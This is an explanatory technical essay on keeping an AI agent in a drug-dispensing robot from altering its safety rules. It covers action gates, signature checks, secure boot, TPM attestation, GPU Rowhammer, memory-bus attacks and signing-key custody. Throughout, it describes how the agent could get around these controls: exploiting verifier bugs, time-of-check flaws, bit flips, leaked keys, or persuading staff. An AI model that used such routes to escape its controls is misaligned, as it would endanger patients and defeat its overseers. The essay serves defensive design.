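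This works only if nothing else can open the drawer. If its motor also accepts commands over the hospital network, the agent can bypass the gate by sending commands directly to the motor. The designers could prevent this by wiring the motor's control input only to the gate. If the motor has to be on a shared network, the gate could attach a message authentication code to each command, using a key that only the gate and the motor hold. The motor would then reject commands from anywhere else.

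The gate also needs figures that the agent cannot falsify. In the robot described so far, the agent records each dose in the table, so it could leave out a 1 g dose and make the patient's total appear to be 2.5 g. The gate would then approve an overdose while applying the correct rule. A better design has the gate record each dose itself when it opens the drawer. The patient's weight and medical history are harder to protect because they come from other people and systems.

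The gate only partly limits what a copy of the agent can do elsewhere. A copy running on another computer cannot open the drug drawer on the ward, but it may still be able to send emails, alter records or ring a nurse and recommend a larger dose. The danger from an unchecked copy depends on how much harm it can do without going through a gate, so the designers have to decide which actions need one.

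Some rules don't suit a gate. The LessWrong participant wanted to forbid heuristics that duplicate other heuristics. Such a rule concerns the agent's thinking, so there may be no outward action to compare with it. A rule against misleading the nurses does concern outward actions, but no simple comparison can establish whether a message is misleading. The designers could have a second language model judge each message, but the gate would then contain billions of numbers that nobody can fully analyse, so it would fail Anderson's third requirement.

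The signature is still necessary when there is a gate. The gate stops the agent from acting on its own version of the rules, but without the signature, anyone who could write to the gate's disk could give it false rules to enforce.

### Checking at load and checking in use

Programs commonly verify a signature once, when they load the file. The gate might then run for weeks using the rules in its memory. If a fault or an attacker changes the limit there from 4 g to 6 g, the file on disk still passes verification and the gate applies the wrong limit until someone restarts it. Loading rules only at start-up also delays genuine revisions. If the pharmacist signs a new limit of 3 g, the gate will go on allowing 4 g until the next restart.

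The way the software loads the file can also defeat the check. Suppose the checker opens the file, calculates the digest 65 and reports success, and another part of the software then opens the file again to read the rules. If the agent swaps the file between those two steps, the software uses the 6 g rule even though every check succeeded. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. To avoid it, the checker should read the file once into memory that the agent cannot write to, then verify and use those same bytes.

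Repeating the check at intervals narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the checker verifies the rules in memory every minute, an agent with access to that memory could install the 6 g limit just after one check, order a dose and restore the 4 g limit before the next. Checking before every dose is practical, since a computer can hash a page of rules in far less than a second. For a large drug database, a Merkle tree lets the checker verify only the entries it needs. But even then the agent might change a number after the checker has hashed it and before the gate compares it with the dose, so keeping the agent out of that memory matters more than checking it often.

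Orders need the same care as rules. Suppose the agent orders 500 mg for the patient who has had 3.5 g. This brings the total to exactly 4 g, so the gate approves the order. If the agent can write to the memory that holds the order, it could change the dose to 1 g before the motor reads it. The gate should therefore make its own copy of the order, check that copy and send the same copy to the motor.

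The gate can also allow an overdose when nobody has changed anything. Suppose two orders of 1 g arrive at the same moment for a patient who has already had 3 g. If the gate starts checking the second order before it has recorded the first, both checks calculate a total of 4 g and succeed, and the patient receives 5 g in total. A gate can prevent this by handling one order at a time and adding each approved dose to the total before it checks the next order.

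### Errors in the checker

A checker can be tamper-proof and always invoked and still give the wrong answer. Java had such an error in its verification of ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The verifier combines them with the file's hash and the verification key, and accepts the signature if the result matches *r*. If *r* and *s* are both zero, the comparison reduces to 0 = 0, which is true for every file and every key. A correct verifier therefore rejects zeros first, but Neil Madden discovered that Java's omitted this check. *Java Cryptography Implementation Mistake Allows Digital-Signature Forgeries* (Schneier, 2022) explains that the affected versions would accept a blank signature on any message.

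The flaw was in Java's code. Nobody had found a weakness in the mathematics, and a longer key would have made no difference. Chainguard's *Is Sigstore susceptible to psychic signatures?* reports that the cryptographic library of Go, another programming language, was not affected. Feisty Duck's security newsletter *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check* says that the error entered Java when programmers rewrote older C++ code in Java. A public set of tests from Google would have exposed it. The Record's *Experts warn of need to patch critical cryptographic Java bug* says that Madden told Oracle, the company behind Java, about the flaw in November 2021, and Oracle released the correction the following April. A hospital whose checker relied on an affected version would have had no protection against someone who knew about the flaw, even with a sound key and a careful pharmacist.

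Experienced programmers still make this mistake. Anthropic's disclosure notice *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the same kind of omission in a signature verifier in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library. The maintainers have since corrected it.

Reading the checker's source code carefully would reveal errors like these, but the machine doesn't run the source code. It runs processor instructions that a *compiler*, itself a program, produces from the source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows why this matters, using a compiler for the C programming language that was itself written in C. Each new version of such a compiler is translated by the previous version, so information can pass from one version to the next without appearing in the source. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer writes once in the compiler's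 source that a symbol stands for character number 11. After that version is compiled, the source can define the symbol by using the symbol itself, and the number 11 exists only in the compiled program.

A hidden flaw can persist in the same way. Thompson described a compiler that inserts a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice the lines responsible, so he had the compiler also recognise its own source and put those lines back into each new version of itself. Once this compiler was in place, he could delete the lines from the source, and the flaw would remain "with no trace in source anywhere".

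The same method would work on a signature checker. The pharmacist's experts could read every line of its source, find it correct and still install a compiled checker that accepts one extra signature. If the supervisor then signed the compiled checker, she would certify the flawed version. Anderson had already warned in 1972 that compilers must be free of such "trap-doors" unless someone can verify their output independently.

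To test whether a compiler has been tampered with, programmers compile its source with an unrelated compiler, which produces a new version of the suspect compiler. They use that version to compile the same source again, then compare the result with the suspect compiler byte for byte. If compiling always produces the same output from the same input, a compiler that hasn't been tampered with will match. The test misses tampering only if the unrelated compiler contains a matching flaw, which is unlikely when different people wrote it.

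Thompson concluded more broadly that you can't trust code you did not entirely create yourself, even if you examine the source. He added that he could have planted the flaw in other tools, or even in the instructions built into a processor, and that flaws are harder to detect at lower levels. He thought it might matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. If the hospital lets the agent help write the checker or maintain its compiler, it has to trust the agent as one of those people.

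### Why skill helps more against code

An agent could make the robot run on the 6 g rule either by forging a signature or by exploiting a flaw in the checker, but skill would help it much more with the flaw. Forging a signature would take billions of years even on the worldwide network of processors that Wang and colleagues imagined, and it would still take millions with a thousand times more computing power. Greater skill would hardly improve the agent's chances of forgery unless it discovered a new mathematical attack.

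Once an agent finds an existing implementation flaw, it may need less than a second to use it. Suppose the checker and the software beneath it contain five usable flaws, and an agent has an independent 1% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. For a more skilled agent with a 30% chance per flaw, it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why nearly all the risk comes from the implementation. Some formal security bounds include a separate term for this risk.

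Evaluations in 2026 suggest that this kind of skill is growing quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can reliably complete, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra was already the first model that OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

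AISI ran the December test on a simulated network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results may not carry over to a real network such as a hospital's. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioning that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. A whole network also gives an attacker far more places to look for weaknesses than a small checker does. The results are more worrying for a checker that depends on a full operating system than for one on a separate machine with a single narrow connection.

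The hospital can also defend itself by having AI models search the checker for flaws before anyone installs it. But it has to find every flaw, because the agent needs only one. If the hospital's model also has a 30% chance of finding each of the five flaws, it will find all of them only 0.24% of the time, compared with 30% if there were a single flaw. Shrinking the checker therefore leaves fewer flaws for the agent to find and gives the hospital a better chance of removing them all first.

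If a search finds no flaw, the hospital still doesn't know whether one remains, just as it wouldn't after a failed attack by Anderson's teams. For a small enough checker, programmers can prove mathematically that the program accepts only files that pass the signature equation and its range checks. Even a more skilled agent couldn't find a flaw that the proof rules out. It might still find one outside the proof, which assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly and that the machine has loaded the program they proved correct.

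## Enforcement in hardware

Even a checker proved correct gives no protection if the robot loads a different program in its place. Adding a second program to check the first doesn't solve this, because a robot able to replace one could probably replace both. The chain of checks has to start with something that no program can rewrite, which requires hardware. This first component is called the *root of trust*, and nothing else verifies it.

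### Memory that software cannot rewrite

The simplest root of trust is *read-only memory* (ROM). The manufacturer builds its contents into the chip's wiring, and the chip has no circuit for changing them later. Even an agent with full control of the operating system cannot alter them through software.

If the pharmacist had the rule base itself built into ROM, nobody could raise the limit to 6 g, but she couldn't lower it to 3 g without fitting a new chip. With signatures, the ROM contains only a short program that verifies them, which should never need to change, and the signed files can stay on an ordinary disk.

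That program needs a record of whose signatures to accept. Every chip of a given model has the same ROM, but each company that builds the chip into a product has its own key. Chip makers therefore include *one-time fuses*, tiny components that an electric current can permanently change from 0 to 1. The robot's manufacturer uses 256 of them to store the SHA-256 hash of its verification key, which takes far fewer fuses than storing a 3072-bit RSA key itself.

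A fuse can't go from 1 back to 0, but one that is still 0 can become 1, so the manufacturer also sets a fuse that disables further programming. Without that fuse, an agent could ruin the robot by setting more of the fuses that store the hash. Installing its own key would still be very difficult, because about 128 of the 256 fuses will already be 1, and the agent would need a key whose hash has a 1 in all of those places. Finding one would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

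A physical *write-protect switch* is less permanent. It connects to a pin on the rewritable memory chip, and while the switch is on, the chip ignores every command to write. To install a new limit, a technician shuts down the agent, walks to the robot, turns the switch off, copies the file and turns the switch on again. If a hospital has 40 robots and each visit takes 15 minutes, every revision takes ten hours of work. Anyone who can reach the switch can turn it off, so the file still needs a signature.

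The write-protect switch has to act on the memory chip itself. The sliding tab on an SD card, by contrast, only signals the card reader not to write to the card, and a reader or its software can ignore the signal.

### The robot starts up

*Secure boot* uses the ROM and the fuses to extend protection to the rest of the software. Each stage verifies the next one and stops if the verification fails. In the robot, the chain might run as follows:

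1. The power comes on, and the processor starts running the program in ROM. No software can make it start anywhere else.
2. The ROM program reads the boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system, along with a verification key and a signature. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to verify the signature on the boot loader.
3. The boot loader contains another verification key, which it uses to verify the operating system.
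4. The operating system verifies the checker and the action gate.
5. The checker verifies the rule base with the pharmacist's verification key, which is part of the checker's own signed file.
6. The gate loads the 4 g limit and starts accepting orders.

Suppose the agent gets write access to the disk and replaces the pharmacist's key with its own. That changes the checker's file, so step 4 fails at the next start. If the agent also edits the operating system to skip step 4, step 3 fails. If it edits the boot loader too, step 2 fails. Signing the edited boot loader with the agent's own key doesn't help, because the hash of that key doesn't match the fuses. The agent can't alter anything below the boot loader without changing the chip.

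Any of these edits would still stop the robot from starting, so the hospital needs to keep a clean copy of the software where the agent cannot change it.

Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key also has authority over the rules, because they can sign a boot loader that starts a different operating system, with a checker that accepts a different pharmacist's key or requires no signature. The pharmacist's signature therefore protects the rules only if every key beneath it in the chain is also in trusted hands.

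Secure boot, like any check at load time, doesn't cover what happens afterwards. If the agent exploits a flaw in the running operating system, it can alter the checker in memory without changing any file. Restarting the robot loads the genuine checker again, but the flaw is still there and the agent can exploit it again.

### What cannot be changed cannot be repaired

If the first program a computer runs is built into ROM, neither attackers nor the program's own developers can change it. This also means that no update can correct a mistake in it.

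In 2019, a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, a way to exploit a flaw in the ROM program that starts iPhones. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion list the affected processors as the A5 to A11, found in iPhones from the 4S to the X and in some iPads, watches and other products. The flaw lets an attacker run their own code before any signature check. Apple couldn't patch it, and the only complete remedy was to replace the device with one that had an unaffected processor.

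Several conditions limited the damage. Hatleback and colleagues explain that as the device starts, the attacker must connect it to a computer and put it into a special recovery mode. Restarting the device undoes the changes, and the attacker still needs the owner's PIN or fingerprint to get at data protected by Apple's separate security processor. An agent running on the phone could not carry out the attack by itself. It would have to get a person to connect the cable, or control another machine that could.

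A second flaw of this kind became public in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* describes usbliter8, which the firm Paradigm Shift found in the next two generations of iPhone processor and in some Apple Watch chips. Usbliter8 combines a hardware fault in the USB controller with a configuration mistake in the ROM program. According to Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, an attacker can use it to start unsigned software. It also requires physical access. Apple can spend far more on checking a short program than a maker of hospital robots could, so the robot's designers should expect that their own ROM might contain a flaw.

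Fuses have the same drawback. The firmware-security company Binarly (2025) points out that Intel's Boot Guard, which verifies the first software a PC runs, relies on a hard-to-update key hash fused into the hardware. If the matching signing key leaks, those machines will keep accepting signatures from anyone who has it. Designers can limit the problem by fusing in several hashes at the factory, each with a spare fuse that can be blown to retire it, but they have to choose the number of hashes in advance.

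### A key marked "DO NOT TRUST"

Most PCs and servers use a more flexible arrangement called UEFI Secure Boot. The device's manufacturer installs the top-level key, called the *platform key*, in rewritable memory. Binarly's *PKfail* explains that this key controls the databases that determine which signatures the machine accepts or rejects.

Binarly (2024) reported that hundreds of device models had the wrong platform key. American Megatrends, which supplies the start-up software for many brands, had generated a key for testing and probably distributed it as an example. Its name included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and device makers were supposed to replace it before selling anything, but many shipped it. The secret half of one such key leaked publicly in 2023, so anyone who had downloaded it could approve software for machines that used it.

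Candid.Technology, citing Binarly, reports that more than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection contained an untrusted key. The affected images were released between May 2012 and June 2024. Techzine notes that a vulnerability database had recorded the problem as early as 2016.

An agent confined to software could exploit this failure. According to Techzine, an attacker needs the leaked key and privileged access to the machine, and Binarly confirms that the attack works from the operating system, without physical access. If the robot's computer were one of these models and the agent gained administrator access, the agent could approve its own boot loader without breaking a signature or finding a bug in the verification code. The altered software would then load at every restart.

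The platform key is in rewritable memory, however, so owners can repair the fault. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, recommends installing the manufacturers' firmware updates and points to a tool for replacing the test key. If a manufacturer had instead fused the hash of the test key into the hardware, anyone with the leaked key could still have signed software for those machines, and no update could have replaced the key.

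### Recording what the machine loaded

In *measured boot*, an alternative approach to secure boot, each stage hashes the next stage's file before starting it and sends the hash to a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security component that is usually a small separate chip. The TPM keeps a running record in a register that starts at zero when the power comes on. Software cannot set this register to a chosen value. It can only *extend* it, which means that the TPM appends the new hash to the register's current value, hashes the combination and stores the result.

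If B, O and C are the hashes of the boot loader, the operating system and the checker, the register ends up as

H(H(H(0, B), O), C)

where H is the hash function. Suppose the agent has installed an altered checker with the hash C′. The operating system sends C′ to the TPM before the altered checker starts running, so the checker can't prevent the entry. It can't erase the entry later either. To restore the expected value, it would have to find some further input that brings the register back to that exact number, which is as impractical as finding a file to match a given SHA-256 hash.

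The hospital reads the record by *attestation*. Its server sends the robot a fresh random number, and the TPM signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the robot from reusing a report signed before the change. If the register value isn't the one the hospital expects, the server alerts the pharmacist.

The TPM itself doesn't block anything, so the robot starts normally with the altered checker and can dispense an overdose before anyone reads the alert. Wang and colleagues describe a boot chain in which the TPM validates each stage and only modules with valid signatures may run. That design combines measurement with secure boot, but a machine can have either without the other.

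Designers can use the record to prevent harm by making something the robot needs depend on it. A TPM can *seal* a secret, releasing it only while the register holds a particular value. If the secret is the key that authenticates commands to the drug drawer's motor, an altered gate would start but never obtain the key, and the motor would ignore its commands. But every genuine update also changes the register, so someone has to seal the key again for each new version.

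A good report shows that the robot loaded the expected files, but not that those files are free of flaws or that the agent hasn't altered the checker in memory since then. The report also depends on the first stage, which nothing measures before it runs. If that stage sends false hashes, the whole record is false.

### Isolation inside the processor

If the checker shares a computer with the agent, a flaw anywhere in the core of the operating system may still expose the checker. *Confidential computing* reduces this risk by having the processor protect a program from the operating system, inside an area called a *trusted execution environment*. Wilke (2025) describes two defences that are supposed to secure this area: access restrictions that keep out all other software, including the operating system, and memory encryption that protects against physical attacks.

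When the robot loads its checker into such an area, the processor hashes the program and encrypts the memory it uses with a key that stays inside the processor. The processor can also sign an attestation report, much as a TPM does. Intel's SGX protects a single program or part of one, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire simulated computer. NVIDIA offers similar protection for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. This protection can cover a model's weights as well as the rules.

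An agent that took over the operating system could not then change the 4 g limit in the checker's memory. It could still stop the checker from running or give the checker false information, since the orders and patient records would pass through the operating system. The designers would therefore need to authenticate those records and keep the motor's key inside the protected area.

Researchers have broken this isolation with software alone. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In February 2025, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash when verifying signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works, so an attacker could load malicious microcode. Both attacks require control over the software that manages the machine, but confidential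 computing is supposed to withstand attackers with that control. An agent that can act only through software could use either attack on an unpatched machine.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Three attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, target the wires between the processor and its memory. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board that someone fits between the two. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and KU Leuven puts the cost of its interposer at under 50 euros. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech developed TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory. Intel credits WireTap to the same two institutions.

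| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Protection affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses, which allows reading, altering and replaying protected data | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data, which the attacker matches with its contents | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted data, from which the attacker extracts keys | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's GPU protection |

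The attacks work because encrypting data does not by itself protect its integrity. An interposer doesn't need the encryption key to replay old data. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the Battering RAM researchers as saying their device can corrupt or replay encrypted memory. Suppose the protected area contains the table of doses, and the patient with 3.5 g on record received the last 1 g an hour ago. An attacker who restored the encrypted contents from before that dose would reset the total to 2.5 g, and the gate would allow another 1 g. The restored data would decrypt normally because the processor itself had encrypted it.

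An agent confined to software can't fit a circuit board to a server, so it could not carry out these attacks by itself. Intel argues that its memory encryption was not meant to prevent them, since they assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware. That defence is reasonable for a hospital that keeps its servers in a locked room, but weaker for one that rents computers from a cloud provider, because many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the provider's staff.

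Stolen attestation keys are more worrying because software can use them afterwards. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can extract attestation keys and that attackers can use them to run AI workloads without any of the promised protection. Extracting a key requires physical access, but if a person did so and the agent obtained a copy, the agent could sign a false report that an unprotected machine was running the genuine checker. A server that accepted reports from any genuine processor would accept it. The hospital could reduce the danger by accepting reports only from the processors in its own robots.

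### Changing memory without writing to it

Everything so far assumes that a program can change memory only by writing to it, which the processor can forbid. *Rowhammer* breaks this assumption. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are in tightly packed rows. If a program repeatedly accesses some rows fast enough, charge can leak from the cells in a neighbouring row and flip bits there, even if the program never writes to that row and has no permission to.

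One flipped bit can be enough to change a rule. The characters 4 and 6 differ in a single bit, so a flip in the right place would turn the 4 g limit into 6 g after the checker had verified the file. However, only some memory cells are weak enough for an attacker to flip, and the target bit has to be stored in one of them.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on a GPU in *GPUHammer*, about a decade after researchers learned of it in ordinary computer memory. Their program ran with ordinary user permissions on an NVIDIA A6000 card that it shared with another user's image-recognition model. They found only eight bit flips across the four sections of memory they tested, but a single flip in the model's weights reduced its accuracy by 56% to 80%.

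The damage is so large because of how computers store these weights. In the 16-bit format the researchers used, some bits record a number's size as a power of two. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. A supervisor's signature on the weights would still be valid, because the file on disk hasn't changed.

This experiment made a model worse, which is easier than giving it a particular new rule. But *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that flipped bits can also give an attacker control. A program could corrupt the tables that determine which program may access which part of the GPU's memory, then read and write any of that memory and go on to take over the whole computer.

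Both attacks assumed that the card's error correction was off, which is the default at some cloud providers. NVIDIA's error correction stores an extra byte with every 16 bytes of data, which lets the card repair one wrong bit or detect two. If three bits are wrong, the card may miscorrect the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

NVIDIA had recommended turning error correction on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with about 16 in the first attack. These included 387 pairs of flips that error correction could detect but not repair, and two triples that it could miss. On an A6000 with error correction on, an ordinary program gained full administrator control of the host computer.

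Lin and colleagues caused bit flips on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but not on the newer cards they tested or on cards with some other types of memory, including the high-bandwidth memory in many data-centre GPUs. OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, relays NVIDIA's advice to combine error correction with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory the card can access. NVIDIA expects this to block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The attack using detected errors fits that expectation, since it needed the IOMMU to be off, but the researchers also took over the host with the IOMMU on by using an undetected triple error.

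An agent confined to software could use Rowhammer if it could run its own programs on a vulnerable card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) makes the same point about agents sandboxed on a GPU. A language model that only receives and produces text can't do this, but many agents can write and run code. OSG warns that a driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

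Rechecking the rules before every dose would catch a changed limit, but not if an agent had taken over the computer doing the checking.

### A separate machine

A gate with its own processor and memory avoids several of these attacks. Rowhammer works between neighbouring rows of the same memory chip, so nothing the agent runs on its GPU can use it to flip a bit in the gate's memory. A flaw in the isolation features of the agent's processor doesn't expose the gate either. The gate still needs secure boot, because someone could tamper with its software during maintenance.

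The designers can keep the orders that cross the cable very simple. Every order could be 12 bytes long, with four bytes each for the patient's number, the drug's code and the dose in milligrams. The gate would discard anything of a different length, and the program that reads the orders would be short enough to test thoroughly. If the agent needs no detailed reply, the cable can be an optical link with only a transmitter at the agent's end and only a receiver at the gate's, so that data physically cannot travel back to the agent.

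The restrictions make the agent less useful. With a one-way link, the robot never learns that the gate has refused an order, so it can't suggest a different drug or alert the nurse. The 12-byte format also has no room for a doctor's explanation that a patient needs an unusual dose. Each field or reply the designers add to handle such cases gives the agent another way to influence the gate and leaves the designers with more code to check.

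The gate also can't rely on patient data that the agent can change, so the hospital may have to buy scales and barcode readers that connect only to the gate. Revising the rules takes more work if the gate has no network connection, because staff have to bring each signed file to it.

A robot, unlike a program on a server, can also act physically. The attacks on Apple's ROM and on memory buses were out of reach only because they require physical access, and the dispensing robot has an arm. If the arm can reach the gate's USB port or write-protect switch, the agent may be able to do what those attackers did by hand. Wang and colleagues exclude hardware attacks from their analysis and put the AI and the system it controls on separate devices. For that exclusion to hold for a robot, the designers have to put the gate in a locked case that the arm can't open and keep the key away from staff whom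 the agent could persuade to open it.

The cable to the gate has to stay, because without it the robot would dispense nothing. The agent can still use the cable to send any order the rules allow, including a permitted dose of the wrong drug.

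## Keeping and replacing the signing key

Even a gate in a locked case will load a 6 g limit if the file has a valid signature. Anyone who can use the pharmacist's signing key can therefore change the rules without going near the robot, and so can anyone who gets the robot to accept a different key.

### Where to keep the key

If the pharmacist stored the signing key as a file on her office computer, any program with access to her files could copy it. She wouldn't notice, because copying leaves the original in place. A *hardware security module* (HSM) prevents such copying. It is a small computer in a tamper-resistant case that generates the signing key and signs hashes without revealing the key. The chip in the USB key that Wang and colleagues describe does the same.

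Two break-ins from 2008 suggest that protecting a signing key with hardware may keep an attacker from copying it, but doesn't always keep them from using it. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes how an attacker got into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. The key was stored on that server and staff typed its passphrase there, so the attacker could have taken the key by recording their keystrokes. Around the same time, someone broke into a signing system at Red Hat, where custom hardware protected the key. Red Hat believes the key stayed secret, but the attacker still used the system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers.

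Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. The two differ somewhat in practice, because an intruder at Red Hat could sign files only until staff shut them out, whereas a copied key works until every machine stops accepting it. But the files the intruder signed in the meantime stay valid. Wang and colleagues conclude that keeping the key inside a chip completely prevents it from leaking through software. Even if they are right, this would not have stopped the Red Hat intruder, who could sign files without copying the key.

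The computer that sends hashes to the HSM thus needs as much protection as the key. It should have no connection to any network that the agent can reach, which is why Wang and colleagues keep theirs offline. Someone still has to copy the rules onto it, and a USB stick can carry malicious software along with the rule file. The signing computer should therefore run nothing from the stick, accept only files in the prescribed format and display the full text before signing it.

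A secure connection to the hospital's rule server is a poor substitute for an offline signature. LWN, a Linux news site, explains that if devices authenticate an update server with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, the server has to hold the private key. An agent that took over the server could then send the robots anything.

Keeping the key in a single HSM is also risky, because if the device fails, nobody can ever sign another revision. Owners usually copy the key in encrypted form to a second HSM at another site, which gives them two devices to guard. HSMs also need replacing as they age. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, generated a new key in 2023 but retired it because the key would have outlived the manufacturer's support for its HSMs. ICANN then moved to another vendor's HSMs and generated a replacement (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root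 Zone KSK Rollover*).

### Valid signatures from the wrong company

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It could spread on USB sticks to computers with no internet connection. To hide on Windows machines, it installed drivers, which are programs that run with the operating system's own permissions. One had a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker, and researchers soon found a related driver signed by another Taiwanese firm, JMicron. The attackers had used the companies' own signing keys, so they didn't need to break the signature scheme.

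Windows accepted the drivers because it trusted many companies to sign drivers, and the attackers needed only one company's key. Suppose a checker accepts signatures from 1,000 companies, and each has a 0.1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one key is stolen that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The robot's checker should accept only the pharmacist's key for rule files, however reputable other signers are.

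### Three signatures out of five

Even then, the rules depend on one key and one person. With *threshold signing*, the hospital gives a key to each of five people and sets the checker to accept a rule base only if at least three of them have signed it. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for rules that need a vote.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting each key, independently of the others. There are 10 ways to choose three keys out of five, so the chance that the thief gets exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances of getting four or five brings the total to 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

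Keys can also be lost when a device breaks or a holder forgets a passphrase or dies. If three of the five keys are lost, the other two holders can't approve anything. The robot will keep applying the 4 g limit, whose signature is still valid, even if new research shows that 4 g is dangerous. The table assumes that each key also has an independent 5% chance of loss.

| Signatures needed (out of 5) | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the holders can't |
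|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures no longer hold if the keys share a weakness. If all five holders use the same model of HSM, and there is a 1% chance that the agent finds a flaw in it that exposes every key, the chance of a forged approval rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. If the whole 5% risk to each key came from a shared cause, such as a single administrator of all five devices, requiring three signatures would be no safer than requiring one. The hospital would need HSMs of different makes, kept in different places and maintained by different people. The holders could also fail together if the agent deceived them all with the same misleading proposal.

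The checker has to count holders and not just signatures, or one person could sign three times. Another approach is to divide a single key into parts. In the toy RSA scheme, the signing key 2753 could become 1000, 1000 and 753. Each holder raises the digest 65 to the power of their own part, and the product of the three results is

65¹⁰⁰⁰ × 65¹⁰⁰⁰ × 65⁷⁵³ = 65²⁷⁵³ = 588 (mod 3233),

which is the ordinary signature. Nobody has to put the whole key together on one machine. This simple version needs every holder to take part, but more elaborate ones allow any three out of five. The checker then needs only one verification key, though the signature no longer shows which holders approved the change. Separate signatures are easier for investigators to use after an overdose.

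### How a key changes hands

The hospital will eventually have to replace its keys, because people leave, hardware wears out and algorithms weaken. A planned replacement, or *key rotation*, usually goes like this:

1. The pharmacist generates a new key pair.
2. She signs the new verification key with the old signing key. The checker verifies her signature and adds the new key to its list.
3. For a few months, the checker accepts signatures from either key, so that robots in storage or under repair can catch up. She signs the current rules again with the new key.
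4. She signs a notice that revokes the old key, and the checker removes it from the list.

Key rotation is a way of writing to the rule base, because anyone who can replace the key can sign new rules. If a hospital guards the rule file carefully but lets its maintenance software change the list of keys, the rules have little protection, since the software could add its own key.

Rotation with the old key also fails when a thief already has that key, because the thief, like the pharmacist, can sign a replacement. Fedora had this problem after its break-in. According to Samuel and colleagues, it sent out its new key in a package signed with the old key, which may have been stolen.

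The usual remedy is a separate *root key* that only approves other keys. The pharmacist signs rules with her everyday key, and if someone steals it, the holders of the root key sign a new list of approved keys that omits it. They may need the root key only once every few years, so they can keep it in a safe. But somebody may have to replace the root key one day too, and a key above it would have the same problem. The chain has to end at a key that the checker accepts because somebody installed it.

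### The key for the internet's names

The largest public example of this problem is the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names like example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that *resolvers*, the servers that look up names for users, can check that nobody has altered an answer. Each level authenticates the keys of the level below it, so .com authenticates the keys of example.com. The top level, called the root, has no level above it to authenticate its keys.

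Resolvers therefore need the root's verification key in their own configuration. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2025), an administrator can install it by hand, the operating system's vendor can supply it in an update, or the resolver can pick it up automatically. In the automatic procedure, a resolver accepts a new key once it has been present in the root, with a valid signature, for at least 30 days. The wait is meant to expose theft. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), an attacker who published a false key would have to stay in control for more than a month before resolvers trusted it. The robot's checker could impose a similar delay, but it would help only if somebody were watching for unauthorized keys.

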